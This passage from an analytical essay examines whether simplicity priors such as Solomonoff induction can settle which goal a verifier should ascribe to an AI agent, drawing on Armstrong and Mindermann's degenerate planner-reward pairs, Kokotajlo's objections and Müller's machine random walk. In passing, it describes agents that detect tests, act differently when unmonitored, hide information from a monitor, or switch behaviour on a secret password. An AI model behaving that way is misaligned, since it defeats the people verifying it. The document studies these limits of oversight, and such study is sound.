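Predictors on different machines also converge. Each universal prior includes the other's hypotheses at a reduced weight, so the probabilities they give any sequence differ by at most a fixed factor. *Realism about the external world* contrasts this with a fair coin and a slightly biased one, for which the ratio of probabilities has no upper limit. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time is 1.02 times as likely as a fair coin to land heads once, but about 400 million times as likely to land heads 1,000 times in a row. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, with probability one, learners whose priors differ by at most a fixed factor come to agree about the whole future of the sequence.

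*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out several of the result's conditions. A computable process has to generate the data. The result also holds only "with probability one", which allows exceptions, and for any two of Solomonoff's predictors there are sequences on which they never come to agree. The order of choices matters too. For two machines fixed in advance, the difference in the sequence's complexity per bit approaches zero as the sequence grows. But if the sequence is fixed first, someone can then choose two machines on which its complexity differs by any amount. An auditor who has a finished log and still has to pick a language is in the second position.

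Sterkenburg also concludes that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds to these results. The proofs only require every hypothesis to have some weight, and they work for any such weights, including rigged ones. This is a problem for a verifier who defends simplicity by appealing to convergence, because a defence that works for all weights gives no reason to believe the simplest goal that fits the evidence over any other goal that fits it.

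One way to avoid choosing a machine might be to average over all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies such an average, which needs a prior over the machines. If that prior includes every universal machine, the average yields the same class of priors over sequences as before. One still has to choose how much weight each machine gets.

### Predictors that a computer can run

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, for much the same reason that none can compute K. The usual reply is that people can approximate it. Rathmanner and Hutter compare the predictor to perfect chess, which no computer can play because it would require searching every line of play to the end of the game. But in 1997 a program that searched a small part of those lines beat the world champion. One approximation to K adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a search can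 abandon programs that run for too long.

Critics have pointed out that this reply undermines the reply about convergence. The problem goes back to Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, and Sterkenburg gives a short version. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and writing down the bit with the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. A computer can produce this sequence by running the predictor, yet the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. Every computable predictor therefore fails to learn some computable pattern.

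One approximation may give probability zero to something to which another gives a positive probability. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem then no longer guarantees that the two will agree. The approximation that allows for it must also give some probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as both are updated on the same evidence.

The defender therefore has to choose between the ideal priors, which converge but which nobody can use, and computable ones, under which a difference between a natural machine and a rigged one may last for ever. Requiring all approximations to rule out the same things would restore agreement, but a universal prior was supposed to rule out no computable pattern. The defender might instead say that they believe the ideal prior and use the approximation only to report it, but it is doubtful that any physical system can hold an uncomputable prior. Sterkenburg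 adds that someone has to decide when to stop refining an approximation and make a prediction. If they use a computable rule, the result is a computable predictor, which has a blind spot of its own. Refining the approximation also may not always bring the prediction closer to the ideal one.

Putnam's sequences are contrived, and a verifier's records are finite, so the practical effect might be small. Li and Teng tried to calculate it in the preprint *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), using AI tools to develop the proofs, which they then checked. They measure an approximation's shortfall from the ideal predictor by its extra log loss, η, the average number of additional bits it would need to encode the data. The approximation adds at most about 0.7η to the total squared error when that error is averaged over all environments by their prior weights. In a single environment μ, however,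 it can add an amount of the order of η × 2^K(μ).

This is because an approximation can predict rare sequences badly with little effect on its average loss. Suppose the ideal predictor gives a certain opening of a sequence a one in a million chance. An approximation could guess at random for the next 1,000 bits after that opening, and its average loss would rise by no more than a thousandth of a bit. But in an environment that always starts with this opening, it would guess at random 1,000 times in a row. An agent with an unusual goal is a rare environment in this sense, so a predictor could do very well on average and still be poor at predicting the agent that a verifier most needs to understand.

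Li and Teng also consider a predictor trained with one machine's prior and tested with another's. If complexities on the two machines differ by up to c bits, their bound on the average error added by approximation grows by a factor of 4^c, which is about a million for 10 bits. All of these guarantees require the shortfall η to be finite. Putnam's argument implies that no computable predictor can keep η finite over an infinite sequence, so in practice the guarantees only cover records of limited length.

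### What evidence does to the odds

Whether any of this helps with goals depends on how evidence enters the calculation. Let g and h be two planner-reward pairs, and let x be the record of what the agent did. By Bayes' rule,

P(g | x) / P(h | x) = [P(x | g) / P(x | h)] × 2^(K(h) − K(g)).

The part in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed behaviour is under g than under h. It does not depend on the description language. The power of two is the prior odds, which depend on the language but not on the behaviour.

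The two verifiers who disagreed about the green exit started with odds of 4,096 to 1 in opposite directions. Suppose they move the green exit to the right, and both assume the agent goes the wrong way in one run out of ten. Each run in which the agent goes to the green exit is nine times as probable if it wants green as if it wants left. After four such runs the likelihood ratio is 9^4, or 6,561, and the verifier who favoured left begins to lean towards green. After eight, that verifier's odds are about 10,000 to 1 for green. The other verifier's odds are still 2^24 times as high, and more runs will not change that ratio, but it hardly matters once both are nearly certain that the agent wants green.

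However, if g and h predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, the likelihood ratio stays at one, and two verifiers who start with opposite odds will never change them. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that every goal has such rivals. For instance, an agent that maximises a reward perfectly acts exactly like one that is perfectly bad at maximising the negative of that reward.

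The convergence theorems still hold in this case, since the two verifiers will agree about everything the agent does next. Rathmanner and Hutter say that, from a purely practical point of view, only predictions matter, not the models behind them. A verifier who only wanted to forecast the present agent's behaviour could accept this and stop worrying about the choice of description language.

But people also use goal ascriptions to decide what to do with a system. Suppose a company wants to make the grid agent better at planning. A better planner should make the agent stop picking up the key if the key only distracts it, but collect the key more efficiently if it wants the key. Two pairs of planner and reward function can both fit everything the present agent would do in any grid and still imply different behaviour for an improved agent. The company could retrain the agent and see what it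 does, but retraining might change the reward function as well as the planner, and the new behaviour would fit just as many pairs as the old.

### Whether the rivals that matter can be tested

The defender's best reply is that the rival explanations that matter for safety usually predict different behaviour somewhere, and that pairs predicting identical behaviour everywhere are mostly of theoretical interest. In the loan example from Smith and colleagues, a model that is planning to hide information from the monitor should change its wording if the monitor is removed, while a model acting on reflex should keep the same wording. When nobody will check the work, an agent that wants to be useful should behave differently from one that wants to look useful. Software is also much easier to test than people, because a verifier can copy an agent, reset it and run it through thousands of variations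 of the same situation.

This view is right about many disputes, probably including most everyday ones. But a difference in behaviour helps only if the verifier can create the situation that would reveal it, and some situations are very hard to create.

One problem is that the agent may recognise a test. An agent that wants to help and an agent that wants to help only when somebody might be testing it behave the same way in every test they recognise, so the likelihood ratio is one. To tell them apart, the verifier needs a test that the agent believes is not a test, and has to know that the agent believes this, which is another claim about the agent's mind.

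Other situations are too dangerous to test directly, such as giving an agent control of a power grid to see whether it would abuse that control. A simulated grid is safer, but it is informative only if the agent treats it like a real one, which brings back the problem of recognition.

Some situations are too hard to find. An agent might behave differently after an event that has not happened yet, or when it sees a particular password. If the password is 128 random bits, a verifier who tried a billion passwords a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

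The bound on errors gives little assurance about how an AI will behave after its release. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that an environment may be simple for a long time and then suddenly change. They also give a bound on future errors, which depends on how many bits it takes to describe the true environment to someone who has already seen the past. If a sequence repeats one image that takes a million bits to describe, the bound on total errors is around a million, but hardly any errors remain after the image has been seen once. But if an agent behaves differently after its release, the test record helps little in describing what it will do later, so most of the errors that the bound allows may still be to come. The bound also counts all errors equally, although a single wrong prediction about a power grid could be a disaster.

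When a verifier can't create a situation in which two hypotheses about an AI's goal predict different behaviour, the prior odds between them stay the same, and the description language determines which one they favour. The defender can say that "wants to help, except when it sees the password" is longer than "wants to help" in any ordinary language. This is a good answer to rivals that consist of a goal plus an exception, but many rivals don't have that form. "Wants to help the user" and "wants the user's approval" are both short, and either could be shorter depending on the language's vocabulary.

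### Asserting only what holds on every machine

A more cautious defender can give up every claim that depends on the machine. Müller adopts this rule in *Realism about the external world*, a written debate with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen about algorithmic idealism. According to this theory, the states of observers are fundamental, and each state is a pattern that a string of bits can describe. A universal prior gives the chance that an observer will go from one state to another, and the physical world is only a regularity in what observers experience.

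These chances depend on the reference machine, so Müller counts as predictions of the theory only statements that hold on every universal machine, provided the machine is fixed in advance and not changed as more bits come in. He accepts that the theory then provides few definite numbers. It implies that after a long enough run of ones another one is almost certain, but it doesn't define "long enough" exactly. He compares this to approximations in physics that hold when some quantity is small, which physicists use successfully without defining "small". McQueen's objections are about what the chances are chances of, and whether the theory lets us dismiss the idea that we are brains formed by random fluctuations, so the debate leaves Müller's rule unchallenged but largely untested.

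Applied to goals, the rule forbids calling one goal simpler than another, as the rigged machine showed. It still lets a verifier reject a planner-reward pair that gives the observed behaviour a probability of zero, because the behaviour refutes that pair on every machine. Once the agent has walked right to reach the green exit, nobody can maintain that it wants the left exit and never makes mistakes. But they can still maintain that it wants the left exit and has some other planner, so the rule does not let a verifier reject a goal by itself.

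The rule also permits verdicts about the long run. Given the two readings with their one-in-ten error rate, if the agent keeps going to the green exit nine times out of ten, the evidence will eventually favour green over left on every machine. But the rule doesn't permit an auditor to say that the evidence favours green now, because for any number of runs, some machine has an initial bias towards left too strong for those runs to overcome. Müller's proviso prevents people from switching machines halfway through, but it doesn't limit how biased the machine was at the start. An auditor who has to sign a report this month can therefore assert very little under this rule.

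A weaker rule would be more useful. Suppose a verdict only has to hold on machines with a limited translation cost to and from some trusted machine V. If g leads h by D bits on V, and the likelihood ratio adds L bits in favour of g, then g is still ahead on another machine U whenever

D + L > K_U(V) + K_V(U).

This is the earlier survival condition with a term for evidence. Each run in which the agent goes to the green exit adds log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Even if the translations took 10,000 bits in total and the two goals started level, a net 3,155 such runs would be enough, which is manageable for a software agent. Leike and Hutter's objection still applies, since somebody has to choose V, but with this much evidence a verifier can tolerate a wide range of machines around V.

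If the rivals predict the same behaviour everywhere, L stays at zero however many runs there are, and only the initial lead counts. Unless evidence from inside the system can distinguish such rivals, even a verifier who follows the weaker rule can choose between them only if one already leads by more than the translation length.

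## The view that all reasonable languages agree and still miss the goal

A rigged language can put any goal first, as the sceptic says, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that ordinary languages largely agree about which planner-reward pairs are among the simplest. Their worry is that these pairs are useless. The pairs are degenerate, meaning that anyone can build them mechanically from the behaviour itself, and none of them describes a goal that a person would recognise. Switching to another ordinary language or observing more behaviour doesn't remove them.

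Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are always close to the simplest, but they only conjecture that the pair a sensible person would endorse is much more complex.

### Three pairs that fit any behaviour

For any policy π, Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs:

- The indifferent pair, (p_π, 0), combines a reward of zero everywhere with p_π, the planner from their first theorem, which always outputs π. On this reading, the grid agent wants nothing and simply walks the way it walks.
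- The greedy pair, (p_g, R_π), has a reward of 1 for the action that π would take and 0 for every other action. Its planner picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward. On this reading, the grid agent wants to take exactly the steps that it takes.
- The anti-greedy pair, (−p_g, −R_π), has a reward of −1 for the action that π would take and 0 for every other action. Its planner picks the action with the lowest reward. On this reading, the grid agent hates every step it takes and always does what it hates most.

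The planner −p does with R what p would do with −R. So (−p)(−R) = p(R), and every compatible pair (p, R) has a counterpart (−p, −R) with the same behaviour and the opposite goal. One reading of the grid agent was that it wants to reach the goal square but keys distract it. In the counterpart of that reading, the agent wants to stay away from the goal square but plans so badly that it goes there anyway, with detours to the key.

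The degenerate pairs have very simple accounts of the agent's mistakes. The indifferent agent makes none because every action gives it the same reward, and the greedy agent makes none because π is the best possible policy for R_π. The anti-greedy agent loses one unit of reward at every step. In a realistic account, a person's mistakes would vary from one situation to the next.

The indifferent pair is the most worrying of these for a verifier, because it also fits the policy of an agent that is planning a theft. If simplicity favoured that pair, the verifier would conclude that the agent wants nothing.

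### A test for languages

To show that these pairs are short in any ordinary language, Armstrong and Mindermann define six basic operations.

| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | a planner p | the pair (p, 0) |
| f₂ | a reward function R | the pair (p_g, R) |
| f₃ | a pair (p, R) | the policy p(R) |
| f₄ | a pair (p, R) | the pair (−p, −R) |
| f₅ | a policy π | the indifferent planner p_π |
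| f₆ | a policy π | the reward function R_π |

A programmer could write each of these in a line or two. Even the greedy planner needs only a loop that goes through the actions and stores the best one so far.

They then chain the operations together, working from right to left:

F₁ = f₁ ∘ f₅ ∘ f₃

F₂ = f₂ ∘ f₆ ∘ f₃

F₃ = f₄ ∘ f₂ ∘ f₆ ∘ f₃

F₄ = f₄.

F₁, for example, takes any pair compatible with π, computes π from it, builds the planner that always outputs π, and combines that planner with a reward of zero to give the indifferent pair. F₂ produces the greedy pair in the same way, F₃ produces the anti-greedy pair, and F₄ reverses the signs of the pair it receives.

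The F-complexity of a language L is the largest number of bits that any of these four transformations can add to any pair:

max [K_L(F_i(p, R)) − K_L(p, R)],

where the maximum is over all pairs (p, R) and all four F_i. It cannot be negative, because reversing the signs twice gives back the original pair. If the first reversal makes the description shorter, the second must make it longer by the same amount. A language is c-reasonable if its F-complexity is at most c, and reasonable if it is c-reasonable for some c that one feels is low enough.

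Unlike a limit on translation costs, this test doesn't require a trusted machine, because F-complexity is a property of a single language. The two standards are still related, because the invariance theorem implies that if V is c-reasonable and the translation costs between U and V total T bits, then U is at worst (c + T)-reasonable.

The test also detects the simplest kind of rigging. Suppose that on the machine where the wall-bumping pair needs one bit, the indifferent pair for the same walk needs 501. F₁ turns the wall-bumping pair into the indifferent pair, which adds 500 bits, so the machine's F-complexity is at least 500.

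But the test still depends on a judgement about what a language should make easy, because somebody had to choose the six operations. None of them takes a policy and returns the goal a human observer would see in it. Armstrong and Mindermann leave out such an operation because nobody knows how to write it in a line or two of code, although people do something like it effortlessly all day.

### What the propositions prove

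Armstrong and Mindermann call two pairs comparable in complexity if their lengths differ by at most c bits, using the same c as in the test for languages. Their Proposition 7 is that all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair compatible with π if the language is c-reasonable.

To prove it, let (p, R) be the simplest compatible pair in L. Applying F₁ to this pair gives (p_π, 0). As L is c-reasonable, this adds at most c bits:

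K_L(p_π, 0) ≤ K_L(p, R) + c.

No compatible pair is shorter than (p, R), so the indifferent pair is within c bits of the minimum. The same argument with F₂ and F₃ shows that the greedy and anti-greedy pairs are too.

Proposition 8 is that in a c-reasonable language, any compatible pair (p, R) and its twin (−p, −R) differ in description length by at most c bits. This is because F₄ turns either pair into the other and adds at most c bits.

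The proofs use no facts about people and do not depend on how complex the policy is. They also don't show that a degenerate pair is ever simpler than the intended one. Proposition 7 would still be true if the intended pair were the simplest of all and the degenerate pairs were at most c bits more complex.

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the result fails in languages designed to make the intended pair exceptionally simple. They argue only that one should not expect this in general.

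### How much room is left for the choice of language

Two more results follow from these definitions, although Armstrong and Mindermann do not state them. The first is that a language in which Occam's razor works well can fail the test. Suppose that L makes the intended pair m bits shorter than one of the degenerate pairs, or than its own sign-reversed version. One of the four transformations turns the intended pair into that other pair, which adds m bits. F-complexity is the largest increase, so it must be at least m. A language that makes the intended pair 30 bits shorter than one of these alternatives therefore fails the test for any c below 30.

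This makes Proposition 7 look less like a discovery about simplicity, because the definition of a reasonable language excludes exactly the languages in which simplicity would strongly favour the intended pair over these rivals. The result's force depends on the claim that ordinary languages pass the test with a small c, which somebody would have to check for actual languages.

In the other result, two pairs of "comparable" complexity can still have prior odds of 2^c to 1. If c is 10, one reasonable language may favour the intended pair over its twin by 1,024 to 1 while another favours the twin by the same odds, a difference of a factor of about a million.

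In everyday programming languages, c could be much larger than 10. Suppose a Python program defines the intended pair. Changing it to output the indifferent pair takes about thirty more characters. A few compute the policy, and the rest define a planner that ignores its input and a reward function that always returns zero. At 8 bits a character, the change adds 240 bits. If there is no shorter way to write the indifferent pair, the simplicity prior favours the intended pair by about 10^72 to 1. In a very compact notation, the same change might take only three bits, giving odds of 8 to 1. A verifier using Python would be certain that the agent has a goal, while one using the compact notation would have real doubts. Anyone who calls both languages reasonable must accept a c of up to 240, and Proposition 7 rules out very little when c is that large.

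A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, noticed a similar problem in the submitted draft. The draft placed the degenerate pairs among a certain number of the simplest pairs, but that number grew exponentially with a constant C. The reviewer thought C might be large because it had to satisfy several inequalities at once, and asked for upper limits on it. The published version has a neater definition but still gives no upper limit on c.

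A small lead can be enough to decide what a machine does. Imagine a machine that serves a person by maximising the reward it expects that person to receive. It gives a probability of w to the reward function R and 1 − w to its opposite, −R. The expected reward is

wR − (1 − w)R = (2w − 1)R.

The machine acts as if it were certain of R when w is above one half, and does the reverse when w is below one half. A one-bit lead makes w equal to 2/3, so one bit in the choice of language can determine whether the machine helps the person or works against them.

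A language can favour the wrong sign without anyone rigging it. Control engineers usually state a goal as a cost function to minimise, so a language designed for them might have a short term for picking the action with the lowest number and need an extra symbol to pick the highest. Such a language could make a sign-reversed pair slightly shorter than the original. The engineers would not be misled, because they know by convention that low numbers are good, but counting bits does not capture that convention.

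Reasonable languages can disagree even more about pairs that are not degenerate. Proposition 7 implies that no compatible pair can be more than c bits simpler than the indifferent pair, but it puts no limit on how much more complex a pair can be. A language could describe the left exit in 8 bits and the green exit in 1,000, with each reversed version as long as its original, and the difference would not add to the language's F-complexity. So the test does not help resolve the verifiers' disagreement about the exits. Reasonable languages agree about the degenerate pairs and about how each pair compares with its twin, but only to within c bits in both cases.

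### Counting running time

One objection is that the degenerate pairs seem inefficient, so a measure that penalised slow programs might favour the intended pair. To choose one step, the greedy planner has to find the reward for each available action, and each time R_π runs the whole policy to check whether it would take that action. With four actions, the policy runs four times.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. Both start with the length of the planner's program plus the length of the reward function's program, and then add a penalty based on t, the time needed to compute p(R):

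Kt = lengths + log t

KT = lengths + t.

Kt and KT both take the minimum over all programs for the planner and the reward function. Under Kt, doubling the running time adds one bit, so running the policy four times instead of once adds only two. Under KT, every step adds as much as one bit of program length, so the greedy pair would be much more complex than the simplest pair if the policy took long to run.

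The indifferent pair has no such problem, because its planner ignores the reward function and runs the policy once. For the other two degenerate pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann allow the planner to read the program that computes the reward function. They write R_π as a wrapper around the program for π. The modified greedy planner checks whether the program it has received is such a wrapper. If so, it extracts the program for π, runs it once and outputs the result. Otherwise, it compares the actions as before. This planner gives the same output as the ordinary greedy planner for every reward function, but given R_π it takes hardly longer than π itself.

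They call this argument a brief sketch, and it extends only Proposition 7. Sign-reversed twins are a separate case. Under Kt, the reversal should add very little complexity, since flipping signs cannot do much more than double the running time. Under KT, each flip would add to the complexity of a planner that calls its reward function a million times, unless the planner had a similar shortcut.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider some proposals to limit the two parts separately. A limit on the complexity of the reward function does not exclude the indifferent pair, because no reward function is simpler than zero everywhere. A limit on the planner does not exclude the greedy pair, because its planner is about as simple as planners get. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but one could then use the indifferent pair in some situations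 and the greedy pair in the rest. For example, the grid agent would want nothing in the left half of the grid, and in the right half it would want to take exactly the steps it takes. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to think that a sensible pair would be simpler than a patchwork like this.

### The conjecture about the intended pair

The conclusion that simplicity misses the goal also depends on the premise that the intended pair is not close to minimum complexity. For Armstrong and Mindermann, the intended pair is one that agrees with human judgements about when people are being rational. They state the premise as a conjecture and support it mostly with qualitative arguments, because formally defining the intended pair would come close to solving the whole problem.

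One argument is that human irrationality is complicated. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, people changed how much they would pay for various goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. An intended pair has to specify how strong this bias is for each person and product, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and it has to do the same for every other bias.

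Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the behaviour does not already imply everything in the long description. If it did, the description's length would not matter. They cite a study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments for one answer. A division of someone's behaviour into goals and mistakes therefore also contains information about the person who makes it. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to make this division and have not found one.

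The submitted draft tried to prove this part by assuming that information about biases adds more than 5C bits to the policy. The NeurIPS reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified, and thought the 5 was chosen to make the proof work. The authors' response persuaded the reviewer that the biases probably are complex even for someone who knows the policy. The published version still presents the claim as a conjecture.

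Armstrong later gave a shorter version of the argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*: a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their full policy, so an observer who knows only the policy must get the rest from somewhere else. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) uses the example of a person who bids for chocolate and prefers either milk or dark. In a simple case of this kind, the person bids more for milk chocolate, either because they prefer it or because they prefer dark but are swayed by the word "sweet" on the label. The bids are the same in both cases, so specifying which one is true takes an extra bit.

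This version does not show that the intended pair is more complex than its rivals. Picking out any explanation from those that fit takes extra information, even the explanation that the person wants nothing. A commenter on the earlier post raised a different doubt, that behaviour also contains much detail unrelated to preferences. The reply was that "people are always fully rational and do what they want" explains all behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. But that explanation needs a reward function that accounts for every quirk of the person's behaviour. Whether it is simpler depends on whether those quirks are easier to describe directly or as the product of ordinary goals and biases, which is the question the conjecture was supposed to answer.

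### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued that the conjecture could be false even if all of Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs are correct. Every degenerate pair contains the policy, so describing one requires describing the policy. The shortest way to do that might be to describe the intended planner and the intended reward function, then apply the planner to the reward function. In that case, a search that started with the shortest descriptions would find the intended pair first. It would find the degenerate pairs slightly later, since each would consist of the intended pair plus a wrapper.

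A hypothetical chess program shows that this can happen. Suppose its planner takes 6,000 bits, including a few odd habits, and its reward function takes 4,000. There are far too many chess positions to list its move in each one, so the shortest description of its policy could well be the 10,000-bit program itself. The indifferent pair would then take 10,000 bits plus a wrapper. Proposition 7 would hold for this program, but the conjecture would not.

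Kokotajlo makes a similar point about the supporting arguments. The complexity of human biases shows that the intended pair is long, but it doesn't show that something shorter produces the same behaviour. People's failure to find a simple method of identifying goals is not decisive either, because physicists trust Occam's razor even though they have not yet found a complete set of laws.

Armstrong answered with a comparison to compressed files. One file unpacks into a picture and a small blank image, and another into the same picture and a large, detailed image. The second file has to be larger if the detailed image is at least partly independent of the picture. The picture stands for the policy, the blank image for the trivial mistakes in a degenerate pair, and the detailed image for the person's real biases.

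Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what is in dispute. If the shortest program for the policy already uses the real biases, the detailed image isn't independent of the picture. Armstrong accepted that there might be a simple way to derive the biases from the policy, but he thought that the claim needed support, and that the failure so far to find such a way was evidence against it. He also explained how to count the extra bits needed to specify the intended program. If n programs are at least as short as the intended one and produce the same policy, it takes about log₂ n bits, or about ten bits for a thousand programs.

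Kokotajlo is right that the proofs leave open the possibility that the intended pair is the simplest, and the qualitative arguments do not rule it out. But he gives little evidence that this is so in the case of people, and he suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient after all. He expects that a better theory of the brain would describe many interacting parts, and that people would then have to argue about which parts count as goals. He also worries about very short programs that simulate a whole universe in which somebody happens to write down the policy. If many pairs are about equally short, the intended one would come first only if simplicity had some special connection to the truth.

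#### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo's other objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as one explains an agent's behaviour by combining a planner with a reward function. Physics also allows degenerate explanations. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a single law that this exact sequence of events occurs. Or the initial conditions could contain the whole sequence, with laws that do nothing. If such constructions show that Occam's razor cannot find an agent's goal, they should also show that it cannot find the laws of physics, and few people would accept that.

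Armstrong's main answer is that physicists need only predictions. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, he imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour general relativity over the angel theory, but this doesn't matter, because both give the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict the same behaviour, but an AI that maximised the preferences in one would act very differently from an AI that maximised those in the other.

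Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, such as whether publishing the launch codes for nuclear weapons would have led to war. A law that says only that one exact sequence of events happens gives the same answer whatever the initial conditions. So physicists do need the right division into laws and initial conditions, and they seem to get it. Armstrong counts such questions as part of prediction and compares answering them to finding a policy, which covers every situation the agent might face.

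The analogy fails at a different point. A physicist can drop ten stones from ten heights and see the same law hold for ten initial conditions, whereas a law tailored to the first drop would fail on the second. Someone observing a person sees one planner acting on one reward function, and cannot give the person nine other goals to test the planner on. The observer therefore lacks the evidence that helps physicists separate laws from initial conditions, and has only the razor to separate the planner from the reward. Kokotajlo is right that degenerate explanations exist in every domain, but they are not equally harmless in all of them.

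#### What survives the exchange

Kokotajlo's example shows that people use something like simplicity when they judge one another. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, gives only when others are watching, and chooses charities that achieve nothing. An observer can excuse each of these facts separately, or suppose that the man wants people to think he cares. The second explanation is much simpler, and many observers would believe it for that reason. But it is simple for them partly because they already have short words for vanity and reputation. Armstrong argues more generally that dividing behaviour into goals and mistakes is simple for someone with a human understanding of minds, but complex for a machine without one.

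A language could include that understanding as a built-in library. Such a language could still pass the F-complexity test, because the library could make the intended pair about as short as the degenerate ones without making it much shorter. The conjecture would then be false in a language that passes the test. Armstrong and Mindermann would count the library's contents as normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about goals and rationality that nobody can learn from behaviour alone.

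Armstrong says he is not very worried about the three degenerate pairs themselves, since two bits of information would be enough to exclude them. He worries that other pairs, almost as bad, would take their place, and that anyone who excluded those too would end up defining the intended pair by hand. Kokotajlo's hypothesis also doesn't affect Proposition 8. Even if the intended pair is the simplest of all, its exact opposite is at most c bits more complex. Kokotajlo can reply that a search by simplicity would still stop at the right pair, however small the difference. That is true, but as the engineers' language shows, an ordinary choice of notation could make the opposite pair simpler.

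### From people to trained networks

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about people, whose goals they wanted a machine to learn and serve. A verifier usually has a trained neural network and its weights instead, but the two propositions apply to the network unchanged. The propositions assume deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, though Armstrong and Mindermann say that the results also hold for policies that involve chance or memory. For a language model, the state can be the whole conversation so far.

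The degenerate pairs are easy to write down if we have the model's weights. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits, so the complexity of its policy is at most 128 billion bits plus the length of a short program that runs the model. The indifferent pair adds only a reward of zero and a planner that ignores the reward and runs the weights.

The case for the conjecture is weaker in some ways when applied to AI. The experiments on anchoring and cultural differences are about people. Researchers have spent only a few years looking for goals in neural networks, and they have much better access to the inside of a network than to the inside of a brain. But a network trained on human writing may have picked up much of the complexity of human motives. People can also disagree about whether a model's flattery is a goal or a bad habit, just as they disagree about one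 another.

A model's statements about its own goals are not enough to establish what it wants. Armstrong's view is that people's statements about their goals are themselves behaviour, and that using them as evidence requires an assumption about when people speak truthfully. This includes statements such as "If I were more rational, I would be exercising now", which seem to separate a goal from a mistake. Using a model's account of its own motives as evidence requires the same kind of assumption.

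Training also supplies a new candidate for the simplest pair. A training procedure takes a reward function and produces a policy, so it counts as a planner, and it forms a compatible pair with the reward function the developers used. This pair can be very short for a small network trained from scratch in a simulated maze. A million 16-bit weights take up 16 million bits, while a training program of 50,000 characters takes up 400,000 bits and reproduces the same weights if it includes the random seed. For a large language model, the training text would normally take up far more bits than the weights, so describing the training instead would not save any bits.

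Kokotajlo's hypothesis looks partly right for the small network, because the shortest known description of its behaviour includes a reward function. Developers can repeat the training with other reward functions, as a physicist can repeat an experiment with other initial conditions. But the reward function in this pair is the one the developers chose. Suppose they rewarded the network for reaching a green exit that was always on the left, and it now goes left even when the green exit is on the right. The training pair still describes the network as wanting the green exit and being bad at finding it. A verifier who accepted the shortest description would conclude that every network trained this way wants what its developers rewarded, and that anything else it does is a mistake.

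Access to the weights might allow a verifier to reject such a verdict. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to suggest that an agent's algorithm can reveal preferences that its behaviour leaves open. Their propositions leave out this kind of evidence, because two programs that compute the same function count as the same planner. To use evidence from inside the network, a verifier would have to add a claim about which parts of the program represent the reward and which do the planning.

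## The view that mathematics can single out a natural language

Armstrong and Mindermann leave readers to judge which languages are reasonable, and people who call Müller's rigged machine U_bad unnatural are making a similar judgement. Some researchers hope to replace such judgements with a definition. If mathematics alone could identify a natural machine, the verifier would no longer have to choose a language. The word "natural" needs a definition because, as *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) finds, people have applied it to machines and programming languages with a wide range of meanings. Rathmanner and Hutter regard the difficulty of agreeing on a formal definition as the major problem.

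A mathematical definition of a natural description language could determine how goals rank by simplicity, or it could only rule out some languages and leave others that give different rankings. A verifier comparing two candidate goals of similar simplicity needs a definition that determines the ranking.

### A random walk among machines

Müller made the most ambitious attempt. He started from the fact that U_bad is far harder to imitate than U_nice. Perhaps unnatural machines are hard to imitate in general, in which case one could measure naturalness by difficulty of imitation, without appealing to anyone's taste.

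He turns this into a random walk. Feeding one bit to a universal machine leaves a new machine, which treats any further input as the old one would have treated that bit followed by the input. At least one of the two possible bits leads to a machine that is still universal, and the walk moves there. If both do, a coin toss decides. From U_bad, the bit 0 leads to a machine that can only print the million-bit string s, so the walk goes straight to U_nice. To return, the coin tosses would have to produce the particular million or so bits that make U_nice imitate U_bad.

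If the walk settled down, it would spend a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, wherever it started. These shares are called the stationary distribution, μ. They are the weights that another step of the walk leaves unchanged:

μ(U) = Σ μ(V) P_V(U),

where P_V(U) is the probability of moving from V to U in one step, and the sum is over all universal machines V. A machine gets a large weight if machines with large weights often lead to it. Müller could then define the probability of a string as an average over all machines,

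P(s) = Σ μ(U) P_U(s),

where P_U(s) is the chance that U prints s on random input. The complexity of s would be −log₂ P(s). Nobody would have chosen a reference machine, and a verifier who wrote each planner-reward pair as a string would have a complete ranking of pairs.

### Why the walk does not settle

Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists on the set of all universal machines. His proof constructs a series of machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, that the walk can enter and never leave.

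M₁ reads its input in blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. If it finds a block that consists only of zeros, it passes the rest of the input to an ordinary universal machine U. Otherwise it goes on to the next block. M₂ is what remains of M₁ after a first block that was not zero, M₃ is what remains after two such blocks, and so on. Every machine in the series is universal, because a block of zeros always leads to U. But the walk leaves M₁ for U only if the next bit is 0, M₂ only if the next two bits are 00, and M₃ only if the next three are 000. The chance that it stays in the series for ever is at least

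½ × ¾ × ⅞ × … ≈ 0.2887.

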